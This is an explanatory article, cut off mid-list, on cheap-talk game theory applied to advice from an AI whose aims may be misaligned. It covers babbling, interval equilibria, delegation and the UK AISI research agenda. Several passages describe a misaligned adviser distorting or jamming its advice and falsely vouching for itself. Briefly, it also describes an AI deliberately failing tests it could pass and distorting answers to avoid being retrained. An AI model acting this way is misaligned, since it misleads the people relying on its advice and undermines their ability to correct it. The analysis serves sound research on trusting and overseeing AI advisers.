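# Cheap talk and strategic communication models of advice from a possibly misaligned AI

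## The advice game and its terms

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", where nonverifiable means that the receiver cannot check a message before acting on it. Most advice fits that description, including most of what an AI system tells its users when it recommends a product, summarises a contract or rates a proposal. Economists use cheap talk models to study how much a person can learn from such advice when the adviser may want something the person does not. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, in which an adviser with a known, moderate bias still conveys a coarse version of the facts. Economists have recently applied the same theory to AI advisers whose aims are uncertain.

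The game has two players. The *adviser* (called the "sender" in the literature), here usually an AI system, at least partly knows some fact, called the *state*, and sends a message. The *listener* (the "receiver"), usually a human, doesn't know the state, and chooses an action after hearing the message.

### One policy, two words

Suppose a city official asks an AI whether a proposed policy is good or bad. The policy is already one or the other, and the official initially gives each a probability of one half. The AI observes which it is and sends a message, which here is either "good" or "bad". The official then revises the probability by Bayes' rule and adopts or rejects the policy.

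Suppose adopting a good policy is worth 1 to the official, adopting a bad one is worth −2, and rejecting either is worth 0. If the policy is good with probability p, the expected value of adopting it is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 2/3. Without advice, p is 1/2, so the official rejects the policy and gets 0.

The official does not observe the AI's aims, which are called the *adviser's type*. In the simplest case there are two types. An aligned adviser has the same payoffs as the official. A misaligned adviser, in this example, gets 1 if the official adopts the policy and 0 otherwise, whatever the policy is like. Aims that favour the same action regardless of the facts are called *state-independent motives*. The *alignment probability*, written α, is the probability the official assigns to the AI being aligned.

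An *equilibrium* is a way for the adviser to choose messages and a way for the listener to respond that together meet three conditions, set out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). First, the adviser can't do better by sending a different message, given how the listener responds. Second, the listener can't do better by taking a different action, given what the listener believes after the message. Third, those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how the adviser actually chooses messages. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the listener should believe after a message the adviser never sends, so the third condition allows any belief in that case.

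### What "good" is worth

Bayes' rule compares how often the word "good" comes up when the policy is good with how often it comes up when the policy is bad. Since the two states are equally likely, the formula is short:

P(policy is good | "good") = g / (g + f)

Here g is the probability of hearing "good" about a good policy and f the probability of hearing it about a bad one.

| Adviser | g | f | Belief in a good policy after "good" | After "bad" |
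|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "good" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | (never sent) |
| Honest with probability 0.8, otherwise always says "good" | 1 | 0.2 | 5/6 | 0 |

The last row can be worked out with a hundred policies, fifty good and fifty bad. The AI calls all the good ones good, whichever type it is. It also calls ten of the bad ones good, because one time in five it is the misaligned type, which always says "good". The official therefore hears "good" sixty times, and it is true fifty times, which gives 5/6, or about 0.83. This is slightly more than 0.8, the probability that the AI is aligned, because the misaligned AI is also right about good policies. For any α, the belief after "good" is 1/(2 − α). After "bad", the official is certain that the policy is bad, because only an aligned AI ever says it.

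The official also learns about the AI from its message. Of the sixty times the official hears "good", forty come from the aligned type, so the official's probability that the AI is aligned drops from 0.8 to 2/3. After "bad", it rises to 1.

At a belief of 5/6 that a policy is good, the official adopts it. Over the hundred policies, this yields fifty gains of 1 and ten losses of 2, an average of 0.3 per policy, compared with 0.5 with an adviser known to be honest and 0 with no adviser. These strategies form an equilibrium because the misaligned AI gets the policy adopted by saying "good", the aligned AI can do no better than tell the truth, and the official's beliefs are correct. With the adviser that always says "good", the belief stays at 1/2 and the official rejects every policy, as with no adviser.

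These figures depend on what the misaligned AI wants. Suppose it wanted to hurt the official, and so called good policies bad and bad ones good. With α at 0.8, the official's belief that the policy is good would be 0.8 after hearing "good". With α at one half, the belief would stay at one half after either word. This is called *jamming*, where a misaligned adviser picks its messages so that an aligned adviser's truthful ones become uninformative.

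### Babbling

In a *babbling equilibrium*, the messages are unrelated to the state and the listener ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behavior. The adviser gets the same payoff from every message when the listener ignores them all, and the listener learns nothing from messages that are unrelated to the state. In the example, both types of AI say "good" about everything and the official rejects everything. If the AI did say "bad", the official could ignore that too, because Bayes' rule does not restrict beliefs after a message that has zero probability in equilibrium.

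The argument for babbling holds even when the official is certain that the AI is aligned, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Both would then get 0, when honest talk would have given them 0.5. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept that babbling is always consistent with rationality but call it "absurd" between players who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. The equilibrium conditions attach no meaning to words, so an adviser could say "swordfish" for one state and "sauerkraut" for the other, as long as the listener knew the code. People instead start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

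This has some formal support. Wolitzky covers a result of Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), who add to the game a vanishingly small chance that the adviser is honest and another that the listener is credulous. If higher states also never lead to lower messages, and higher messages never lead to lower actions, only the most informative equilibrium survives in the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model. Whether interests are shared or conflicting seems to matter in a similar way when the adviser learns by trial and error. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves a lower bound on welfare for a simple reinforcement-learning adviser whose interests match the listener's, and finds that no stable language emerges when their interests conflict.

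We can't assume, though, that the players will reach the most informative equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows which of two tasks needs doing but would earn more, as a manager, if she kept this to herself. In one equilibrium she reveals the task, but this requires the employer to interpret even "I refuse to tell you" as naming one of the tasks.

So a babbling equilibrium is weak evidence that advice is worthless. It is stronger evidence if every equilibrium is uninformative, and Wolitzky gives two cases where this happens: the adviser's gain is exactly the listener's loss, or the listener has a yes-or-no choice and the adviser always wants a yes. An official who knew for certain that the AI was misaligned would be in the second case.

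Some of the newer models also rule out babbling partly by assumption. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) assumes that the aligned adviser reports truthfully, so only the misaligned one chooses what to say. With α at 0.8 in the policy example, the misaligned AI could not make the advice uninformative, because the adviser would say "good" at least 80% of the time for good policies and at most 20% of the time for bad ones.

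### What cheap talk is not

A *costly signal* persuades because the sender would lose by sending it if the claim were false. Suppose an adviser gains 3 if a good policy is adopted and 1 if a bad one is, and must spend 2 to make its case. It will spend the 2 only when the policy is good, so the spending shows that the policy is good. The standard example, from Michael Spence's work in the 1970s, is education that is worthwhile for able workers but not for less able ones. An AI's statement that a policy is good is not a costly signal, because typing it takes the same effort whether or not it is true.

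With *checkable evidence*, the adviser can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the facts limit which messages it can send. Suppose a successful pilot study exists only for good policies. An AI that wants a policy adopted will show the official such a study whenever there is one, so the official can treat its absence as evidence against the policy. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat an AI's capabilities the same way. A model can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its capabilities.

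*Commitment* means that the adviser binds itself, before it learns the state, to a known rule linking states to messages. *Bayesian persuasion* is the model of advice in which the adviser has full commitment. The 0.8 adviser is not an example merely because the official knows how often it calls a bad policy "good", since that knowledge does not bind the adviser. If an AI that always wants adoption announced that it would call only one bad policy in five "good", it would still prefer to say "good" every time it faced a bad policy, and nothing in a cheap-talk game would stop it. The listener could instead commit in advance to a response to each message, an arrangement economists study as delegation.

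Which of these fits an AI adviser is partly a question of fact. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap talk rather than persuasion because a language model gives advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. That seems right for an ordinary chat with a commercial system, but it may not hold for every system. An AI, unlike a human consultant, might be able to open some of its code or written reasoning to inspection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raises that possibility in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda.

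### Before the decision, or ever

A "nonverifiable" message may be one the listener cannot check before the decision, or one the listener can never check. An official who adopts a policy on the AI's word could not test the claim first, but the results may be plain to everyone two years later. In models with *outcome observation*, the listener acts and then learns what the state was.

Most classical models assume only that the listener cannot check the advice before acting. Crawford and Sobel's game ends with the action, so anything the listener learns later does not affect it. Reputation models must also assume that the listener learns something afterwards, because otherwise an adviser could not build or lose a reputation. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which applies such models to people delegating to AI systems, notes that in most of this literature the listener learns about the adviser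 whatever action the listener takes. The policy example does not fit that assumption. If the official adopts the policy, its results can be observed, but if the official rejects it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked or whether the AI was telling the truth. For some questions, nobody learns the answer whatever anyone does, so theorems about advisers whose past claims are eventually checked do not automatically apply to them.

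### How the theory reached AI, and what "misaligned" means in it

AISI's agenda names four parts of this theory (cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, persuasion and delegation) as likely to help explain what a strategic AI would choose to reveal. This matters in practice because some safety proposals depend on getting honest answers from AI systems, and because if people could rely on a model's honesty, they might use that model to supervise or design others. The agenda also includes the question of how to safely use a model already known to be misaligned.

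In 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants of a £27 million programme, including one to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues. Their project studies how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and how designers might use their ability to make an AI remember or forget. The September 2026 paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris acknowledges the grant. It goes beyond the advice game because its AI agents act as well as report, and its human designer commits to a scheme of rewards.

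In all this work, "misaligned" describes the adviser's payoff function. When the state is a number θ and the listener picks a number a, the listener's payoff is usually −(a − θ)² and the adviser's is −(a − θ − b)². The *bias* b is the distance between the action the adviser wants and the action best for the listener. If the best budget for the listener is 40 and b is 10, the adviser wants 50. Other models give the misaligned adviser state-independent motives, like the AI that always wants the policy adopted. Dworczak and Smolin assume an adviser that tries to minimize the listener's payoff. For this case they derive a *trust region*, the set of reported beliefs that a cautious listener takes at face value. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, likewise define alignment by whether the AI's objective matches that of the person delegating to it. Results proved for one type of misaligned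 adviser often fail for another.

None of this requires the AI to have desires or intentions in any richer sense. Bergemann and colleagues compare their position to that of an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how the brain produces a bid. On one reading they offer, an AI's "preferences" are only a summary of its stable choices and need not correspond to any internal mental state. The models do require those choices to be coherent enough to summarise. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models often pass standard tests of consistency, but they concede that the measured preferences can shift with the prompt, so a payoff function may describe a model under particular instructions rather than the model in general.

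Most of the economic literature treats the adviser's payoff function as fixed, but developers can retrain an AI in response to what it has said, a complication that rarely arises with human advisers. AISI's agenda points out that a model aware of this may have an incentive to avoid being changed, which would give it a reason to distort its answers that is unrelated to the question.

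## The case that uncheckable advice tells the listener nothing

Sending a message doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff, and a common argument for dismissing unverifiable advice is that nothing therefore keeps the adviser honest. Farrell and Rabin think this argument is confused, because the listener may act on the message, and an adviser who shares the listener's aims would also suffer from a bad action. A sceptic therefore needs an assumption about the adviser's aims. The case for scepticism is strongest when the listener knows that the adviser is misaligned, so that α is 0.

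### Directly opposed interests

Suppose that whatever the listener gains, the adviser loses. Let v be the most the listener can expect without advice. Then the listener gets exactly v in every equilibrium, for two reasons:

1. The listener can ignore all messages and take the action that is best without advice, which is worth v. So no equilibrium gives the listener less than v.
2. The adviser can choose its messages at random, without regard to the state. However the listener responds, the resulting action is then unrelated to the state, and no such action is worth more than v on average. If an equilibrium gave the listener more than v, the adviser could do better by babbling, so it would not be an equilibrium.

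The listener might still learn something, but nothing that is worth anything.

The proof needs the payoffs to be exact opposites. As Wolitzky notes, it fails if the two players only rank the actions in opposite orders. Suppose a homeowner is choosing between two builders, one good and one bad, without knowing which is which. The homeowner gets 10 from the good builder and 0 from the bad one, and the adviser gets the reverse. The homeowner can also split the job between them, which is worth 9 to each player if the job splits well and 1 to each if it doesn't, with equal probability. The two players always rank the three options in opposite orders, but they agree on whether splitting the job is better than tossing a coin between the builders, which is worth 5 on average to each player. So the adviser can truthfully tell the homeowner whether the job splits well. If the homeowner splits the job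 when it does and tosses a coin when it doesn't, the average payoff is 7, compared with 5 without advice.

### An adviser that always wants more money

Most conflicts of interest are less hostile than this. Suppose an AI advises on the budget for its own project. The right budget is 20, 50 or 80, each equally likely, and only the AI knows which. After hearing the AI's message, the listener sets the budget at whatever figure seems right on average. The AI always wants as much money as possible.

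If the message "80" led to a budget of 80 and "20" led to a budget of 20, the AI would always say "80". More generally, the AI would never send a message if another one led to a larger budget, so every message it uses must lead to the same budget. That budget must be 50, because the listener's beliefs are right on average. If the listener's loss is the square of the error, the average loss is 600, the same as with no advice.

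Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study the general case of advisers with state-independent motives. Such an adviser must get the same payoff from every message it uses, so advice is worth nothing to either side when the listener has a single yes-or-no choice and the adviser always wants a yes.

The condition does not always rule out information, though. In the budget example, the AI could truthfully say whether the right figure is 50 or one of the two extremes. Either message leads to a budget of 50, so the AI has no reason to lie. Lipnowski and Ravid show that an informative equilibrium exists whenever there are at least three states, although the information may not change what the listener does.

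Uncheckable advice can change what the listener does if the adviser doesn't always want the action to move in the same direction. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a broker who earns a fee on every trade. Suppose an investor's ideal holding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the current holding is 0.5, and the fee is 0.05 per unit traded. The broker tells the investor whether the ideal is above or below 0.5. The investor then expects it to be 0.75 or 0.25 and, allowing for the fee, moves to 0.70 or 0.30. Either way the investor trades 0.2 units and the broker earns the same fee, so the investor can believe the advice.

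### Copying

An adviser might try to get around the problem by vouching for itself. Suppose α is 0.8 and the AI begins with "I am on your side". If an aligned AI says this with probability s and a misaligned one with probability t, then by Bayes' rule:

P(aligned | assurance) = αs / (αs + (1 − α)t)

This is more than 0.8 only if s is greater than t. But if the assurance did raise the listener's trust, a misaligned AI that benefits from being trusted would always give it too, so t would be 1 and the assurance could not raise the probability above 0.8. A longer or more detailed assurance does no better, as long as a misaligned AI can produce the same text at no cost.

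Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a job candidate who wants the more demanding job whether or not she is able to do it. They call a type of speaker "self-signaling" if she wants the listener to think she is that type exactly when she is. Neither the able candidate nor the less able one meets this condition, because both want the employer to think they are able.

This argument applies only to statements that a misaligned adviser also wants the listener to believe. In the policy example, a misaligned AI would not have wanted the listener to believe the policy was bad, so calling it bad proved that the AI was aligned. That statement is therefore better evidence of the AI's aims than anything it says about itself. It is not reliable evidence if the adviser might want to hurt the listener, because such an adviser would call good policies bad too.

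### What an adviser with fixed motives can still say

The budget argument depended on the adviser having only one thing to exaggerate. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that an adviser with fixed motives who knows about two or more things can credibly compare them.

Suppose an AI shopping assistant earns the same commission on product A as on product B, and nothing if the customer buys neither. Each product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the AI knows both values. Keeping the money is also worth between 0 and 1 to the customer, but only the customer knows how much. The AI can't influence the customer by saying that both products are excellent, because it would say so whatever their actual values.

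But the AI can say which product is better. On average, the better product is worth 2/3 and the worse one 1/3. If the AI says A is better, the customer buys A when keeping the money is worth less than 2/3, which happens with probability 2/3. If it says B is better, the customer buys B with the same probability. The AI earns the same either way, so it gains nothing by lying and the customer can believe it.

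Advice about which of the two products is better helps both the seller and the customer. Without it, each product is worth 1/2 on average and the chance of a sale is 1/2. The advice raises the customer's average payoff from 0.625 to about 0.72, even though the customer doesn't learn whether either product is any good.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result can hold even when the adviser gains more from some options than from others. In one of their examples, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are and wants its audience to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first. Each possible pair of severity levels is a point in a square, and a line through the centre divides the square in two. The network says which side of the line the truth is on, and the audience then estimates how serious each scandal is. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two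 sides, so the message the network liked better at the start is the one it likes less at the end. Somewhere in between, it must like both messages equally, and with that line it has no reason to lie.

If the seriousness of each scandal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, we can calculate this line. When the network plays up the first scandal, the audience's estimates are about 0.56 for the first and 0.26 for the second. When it plays up the second, they are about 0.44 and 0.74. If the first scandal counts four times as much as the second, both pairs add up to 2.5. So the network can shift opinion a lot on the scandal it cares less about, but only a little on the other.

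The adviser can also make a series of such comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when the adviser's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates, as it is here, the adviser can reveal almost everything except that sum. An adviser on ten projects could credibly reveal information in nine dimensions, leaving out only the weighted total it wants to inflate.

The harm from differing interests is clearer when the listener has to pick one option. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank that gets a payoff of 2 if a lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, and 0 if neither passes. One reform is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. In Wolitzky's version, the lawmaker gains 1/3 from the good reform and loses 1 from the bad one, so the lawmaker needs to be at least 3/4 sure that a reform is good before passing it.

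If the lawmaker followed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In Lipnowski and Ravid's equilibrium, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is the good one, and also one time in three when it is not. After hearing "2", the lawmaker is exactly 3/4 sure that reform 2 is good and passes it half the time. After hearing "1", the lawmaker is certain that reform 1 is good and always passes it. Both recommendations are therefore worth 1 to the think tank. The advice is worth 1/9 to the lawmaker, compared with 1/3 if it were honest and 0 without it. All of this 1/9 comes from recommendations of reform 1, which the think tank likes less.

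In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh find the same pattern in a simpler sales model, which they also tested in a laboratory. One of two products, A or B, is good and the other is worthless. If A pays one and a half times the commission on B, the seller recommends A in half the cases where B is better, and buyers accept a recommendation of A only two-thirds as often as one of B. This kind of equilibrium disappears once one commission is more than double the other, although comparisons can still be informative at larger gaps when the products can differ in more ways.

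An adviser that earns the same commission on every alternative may still compare them dishonestly. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che and colleagues, considers an adviser that agrees with the listener about which alternative is best but is keener than the listener to avoid the outside option of choosing none of them. The adviser will sometimes recommend a worse alternative if the listener is more likely to accept it.

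A single listener cannot lose on average from extra information, but a group that decides together can. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a jury that must be unanimous to convict, where some jurors care whether the defendant is guilty and others care whether the defendant deserves punishment. If the strength of the case on each issue and the jurors' standards are all spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of conviction is 1/4 when the defence says nothing. It falls to 2/9 when the defence says which issue is weaker for the prosecution. Every juror is worse off on average, because each group of jurors blocks some convictions that the other wants.

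In all these examples, the adviser is exactly indifferent between its messages, and tells the truth (or lies just often enough) only because it has no reason to do otherwise. Suppose the shopping assistant earned slightly more from one of the two products, and the customer didn't know which. If the customer took both recommendations equally seriously, the AI would always recommend the product that earned it more, and its comparison would give the customer no information. Wolitzky raises this worry about the whole class of models and considers it unresolved.

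This argument has some partial answers. Even a slight dislike of lying may keep an adviser honest if it outweighs the difference in commission between the products. Chung and Harbaugh include this dislike in their model and get a unique equilibrium. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an adviser can make credible comparisons whenever it knows about more dimensions than it has possible motives. A third product would therefore help a customer who knows that the AI favours either A or B but not which. They also find that comparisons usually remain credible when one motive is much more likely than the others. These results don't cover an adviser that could have almost any aims, which may be the more realistic assumption for an AI whose alignment is in doubt.

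We also shouldn't expect a simple general rule for when the sceptic is right. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a cheap-talk game has any equilibrium that gives the listener more than babbling does, so no efficient method can decide this for every game unless P = NP.

### Whether babbling is a reasonable prediction

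Since babbling is always an equilibrium, a sceptic could accept everything above about comparisons and still predict that the listener will learn nothing.

Economists usually eliminate implausible equilibria by restricting what the listener may believe after an unexpected message. This doesn't work for cheap talk. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains that an adviser can babble by sending every possible message some of the time without lowering its payoff, and then no message is unexpected.

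Joseph Farrell's 1993 proposal, *neologism-proofness*, assumes instead that the adviser can always say something new and that the listener will understand it. A new message of the form "the truth is in this set" is credible if the advisers who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. Farrell rejects any equilibrium that a credible new message would upset. In the policy example, the official rejects every policy if the two are babbling. If the official knows that the AI is aligned, the AI would gain from having "this policy is good" believed when the policy is good and lose when it is bad, so the message is credible and Farrell's test rules out babbling. If the official knows that the AI is misaligned, the AI wants the message believed whether the policy is good or bad, so the message is not credible and the test does not rule out babbling.

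That seems right in both cases, but Farrell's test is often too strict. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, it rejects every equilibrium outcome, including the most informative, whenever there is more than one.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, which they call "no incentive to separate". It applies when the adviser wants a somewhat higher action than the listener does. An equilibrium passes if an adviser who sees the lowest possible state would not prefer to reveal it. The idea is that the listener should believe such an admission, since the adviser normally wants the listener to think the state is higher than it is.

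Suppose the right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the AI wants 10 more than the right figure. Under babbling the budget is 50. If the right figure is 0, the AI wants 10, so babbling misses its ideal by 40. Revealing that the figure is 0 would produce a budget of 0, which misses by only 10. The AI would rather reveal it, so babbling fails. If the AI wanted 30 more, babbling would miss by 20 and revealing the figure would miss by 30, so babbling would pass. In this example babbling passes only when the bias is at least 25, and it is then the only equilibrium outcome. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that under a standard regularity condition only the most informative equilibrium passes.

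Several other arguments also favor informative equilibria over babbling. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) lets the adviser file a formal report alongside informal talk, with a small penalty for misreporting. Any such penalty, however small, eliminates babbling from the equilibria he considers, unless it was the only equilibrium to begin with. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) rule out dominated strategies, which leaves a single informative equilibrium, and show that players who keep adjusting to each other converge on it.

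But Gordon and colleagues assume that players use monotonic strategies, and Chen and colleagues need a similar condition on the order of messages for their result with honest advisers and credulous listeners. Without that condition, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium, including babbling, can survive the addition of these honest and credulous players. So these arguments assume that players already use words in roughly their ordinary order, and show that babbling is then unlikely. The assumption is reasonable for people talking to a language model.

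These arguments also do not help a listener whose adviser always wants a bigger budget. Chen and colleagues note that no informative outcome is possible in that case, and that babbling passes their test because a budget based on the lowest state is the adviser's worst outcome.

It seems to matter whether the adviser benefits from making a comparison. The shopping assistant does, since its chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also consider a seller who auctions an object with two attributes to bidders who value them differently. If the attributes and the bidders' tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected price is 1/2 when the seller says nothing. When the seller says which attribute is stronger, the expected price rises to 8/15 with four bidders but falls to 4/9 with two, because the information spreads their bids further apart. The seller with two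 bidders would rather stay silent but, like Farrell and Rabin's job applicant, cannot do so in the informative equilibrium. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are reasonable, although the standard tests don't eliminate them. Babbling is therefore more plausible when the adviser would lose by making the comparison.

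## The case that a biased adviser still gives coarse, usable advice

An AI that wants only a slightly larger budget than the listener does would still dislike one that was far too large. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information an adviser can credibly convey because of this shared interest. If the adviser always wanted more money, the listener could not believe what it said about the right budget.

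In the standard case, the right budget θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, say in millions of dollars. The AI knows θ, the listener sets the budget a, and both know the bias b. Their losses are again squared, (a − θ)² for the listener and (a − θ − b)² for the AI. Suppose b is 0.12, or $120,000. Without advice, the listener sets the budget at 0.5 and has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

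### Why exact figures fail

If the listener took the AI's figures at face value, the AI would say 0.42 when the right budget was 0.30 and get what it wanted. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.12 from every figure, so the AI would say 0.54 instead, and so on without end. The same problem arises with any code that lets the listener work out θ exactly, because the AI could send the message meant for θ + b. So no equilibrium reveals the state exactly, however small b is.

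This argument works only if the AI can exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If b is 3/16, an AI that sees 0 will claim 1/4, because the resulting action misses its ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. But if b is less than 1/8, claiming the next state up would overshoot the AI's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so the AI tells the truth. An adviser with a small bias can therefore be completely reliable when the possible answers are far apart. With more closely spaced states, the same bias eventually makes exact reports impossible again.

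### Why "low" and "high" can work

Suppose the AI says only "low" or "high", and the listener takes these to mean below or above 0.5. The listener then sets the budget at 0.25 or 0.75. With b at 0.12, the AI says "high" when θ + 0.12 is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, which happens whenever θ is above 0.38.

A listener who realises this will set the budget at 0.19 after "low" and 0.69 after "high". The AI will then say "high" whenever θ is above 0.32. Further corrections move the boundary to 0.29, then 0.275, and it settles at 0.26, where "low" leads to a budget of 0.13 and "high" to one of 0.63. An AI that sees exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between those budgets, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers 0.13 for any lower θ and 0.63 for any higher θ. Neither side has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium.

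### The general rule

Every equilibrium of this game divides the possible states into intervals, and the AI in effect reveals only which interval the state is in. Wolitzky proves this by comparing any two budgets that the AI's messages can lead to. The AI likes both equally in one state, prefers the smaller budget in every state below it, and prefers the larger budget in every state above it, so the states that lead to the smaller budget all lie below those that lead to the larger one. The proof also shows that the budgets must be at least b apart, which limits how many there can be. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

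To find the intervals, let t₁, t₂ and so on be the boundaries, and a₁, a₂ and so on the budgets the listener sets. At a boundary the AI must be indifferent between the budgets on either side, so its ideal is halfway between them:

tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁) / 2

Each budget is the midpoint of its interval, because every state in the interval is equally likely:

aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ) / 2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

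tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first interval has to have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible N is

N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two intervals need 4b to be less than 1, so the AI can tell the listener something only if b is below 1/4.

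Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate the most informative equilibrium for four sizes of bias. The squared error within an interval of length ℓ averages ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the listener's average loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals.

| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries between them | Listener's average loss | Reduction compared with babbling |
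|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

Even at a bias of 0.12, when the AI can only say "low" or "high", its advice removes more than half of the listener's loss. For a small bias b, the loss is roughly b/3, so it shrinks towards zero as the AI's aims approach the listener's.

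The intervals get longer in the direction of the bias. At b = 0.04, an AI that wants too much money can be fairly precise about a small budget, but its top message covers every budget from 0.51 to 1. The listener therefore learns more from a recommendation that goes against the adviser's known bias.

Follow-up questions don't overcome these limits if only the adviser has anything to report, because a series of answers then amounts to one long message. Suppose the listener hears "high" from the AI with a bias of 0.12 and then asks whether the figure is above or below 0.39. That question alone could get an honest answer, but an AI that expected it could say "high" first and then "below 0.39", which would lead to a budget of about 0.33. The AI would prefer this to the 0.13 that follows "low" whenever θ was above about 0.11, so "high" would no longer mean above 0.26.

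### Who bears the loss

The AI doesn't gain from this vagueness. The listener allows for the bias, so the budget is right on average and doesn't include the extra 0.12 the AI wants. Hasani Balyani and colleagues show that the AI's average loss is always the listener's loss plus b². At b = 0.12, that is 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium, compared with 0.014 if the AI could reveal θ exactly and be believed.

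So before it learns θ, the AI would like to promise complete honesty, but cheap talk gives it no way to bind itself.

The listener has the same problem. If the listener promised to set the budget at θ + 0.12, the AI would reveal θ. The AI's loss would be zero, and the listener's would fall from 0.035 in the two-interval equilibrium to 0.014, so both would be better off. But after learning θ, the listener would rather set the budget at θ, and an AI that foresaw this would not reveal θ.

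### Letting the adviser decide

The listener can make that promise binding by handing over the decision. The AI then sets the budget at θ + b, and the listener loses b². In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows that a listener does better to delegate to a better-informed adviser than to listen to it, if the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the listener's uncertainty.

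In the budget example, the listener's loss from talk with N intervals works out as

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first part is the listener's loss if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With two or more intervals, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second part alone is at least b², the loss from delegation. Delegation is therefore better for the listener whenever the AI could have given any useful advice. At b = 0.04, the listener loses 0.0016 by delegating, about an eighth of the loss from talk. Delegating is also better than ignoring the AI until b reaches about 0.29, beyond the point where talk becomes useless.

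The listener can do a little better by delegating with a limit. With this distribution of budgets, the best limit is 1 − b. At b = 0.12, the AI may spend up to 0.88, and the listener's loss falls from 0.0144 to 0.0121.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the listener worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to count against having a person approve every action an AI proposes, but people often want that approval because they fear the conflict is extreme.

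Delegation isn't always better than communication, even when the adviser's bias is small. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), the adviser chooses what to find out. If it will make the decision itself, it learns only what serves its own aims. If it has to persuade a listener, who will discount that kind of information, it may choose to learn things that are equally useful to both, and then communication is better than delegation. This could matter for an AI that does its own research before giving advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that, for some sizes of bias, having the adviser report through an intermediary with the opposite bias is also better than delegation.

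The most important condition is that the listener knows the bias is small. Suppose b is probably 0.04, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 1, so that the AI would overspend by a million dollars. The average loss from delegating is then about 0.10, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Because the loss grows with the square of the bias, a small chance of a large bias can matter more than the bias the listener expects. A firm limit of 1 on the budget would reduce the average loss to about 0.035.

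### When the listener does not know the bias

*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) reviews models in which the listener is unsure of the adviser's bias, b. In Morgan and Stocken (2003), the adviser shares the listener's aims with some probability, and in later models the direction of the bias is also uncertain. The adviser gains some power from this uncertainty, but its messages still divide the states into intervals and lose information.

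Not knowing the bias is sometimes better for the listener. Suppose the AI wants either 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little, with equal probability. If the listener knew which, b would be above 1/4 and the AI could say nothing useful. If the listener doesn't know, "low" and "high" can still work:

- An AI that wants too much says "high" whenever θ is above 0.2.
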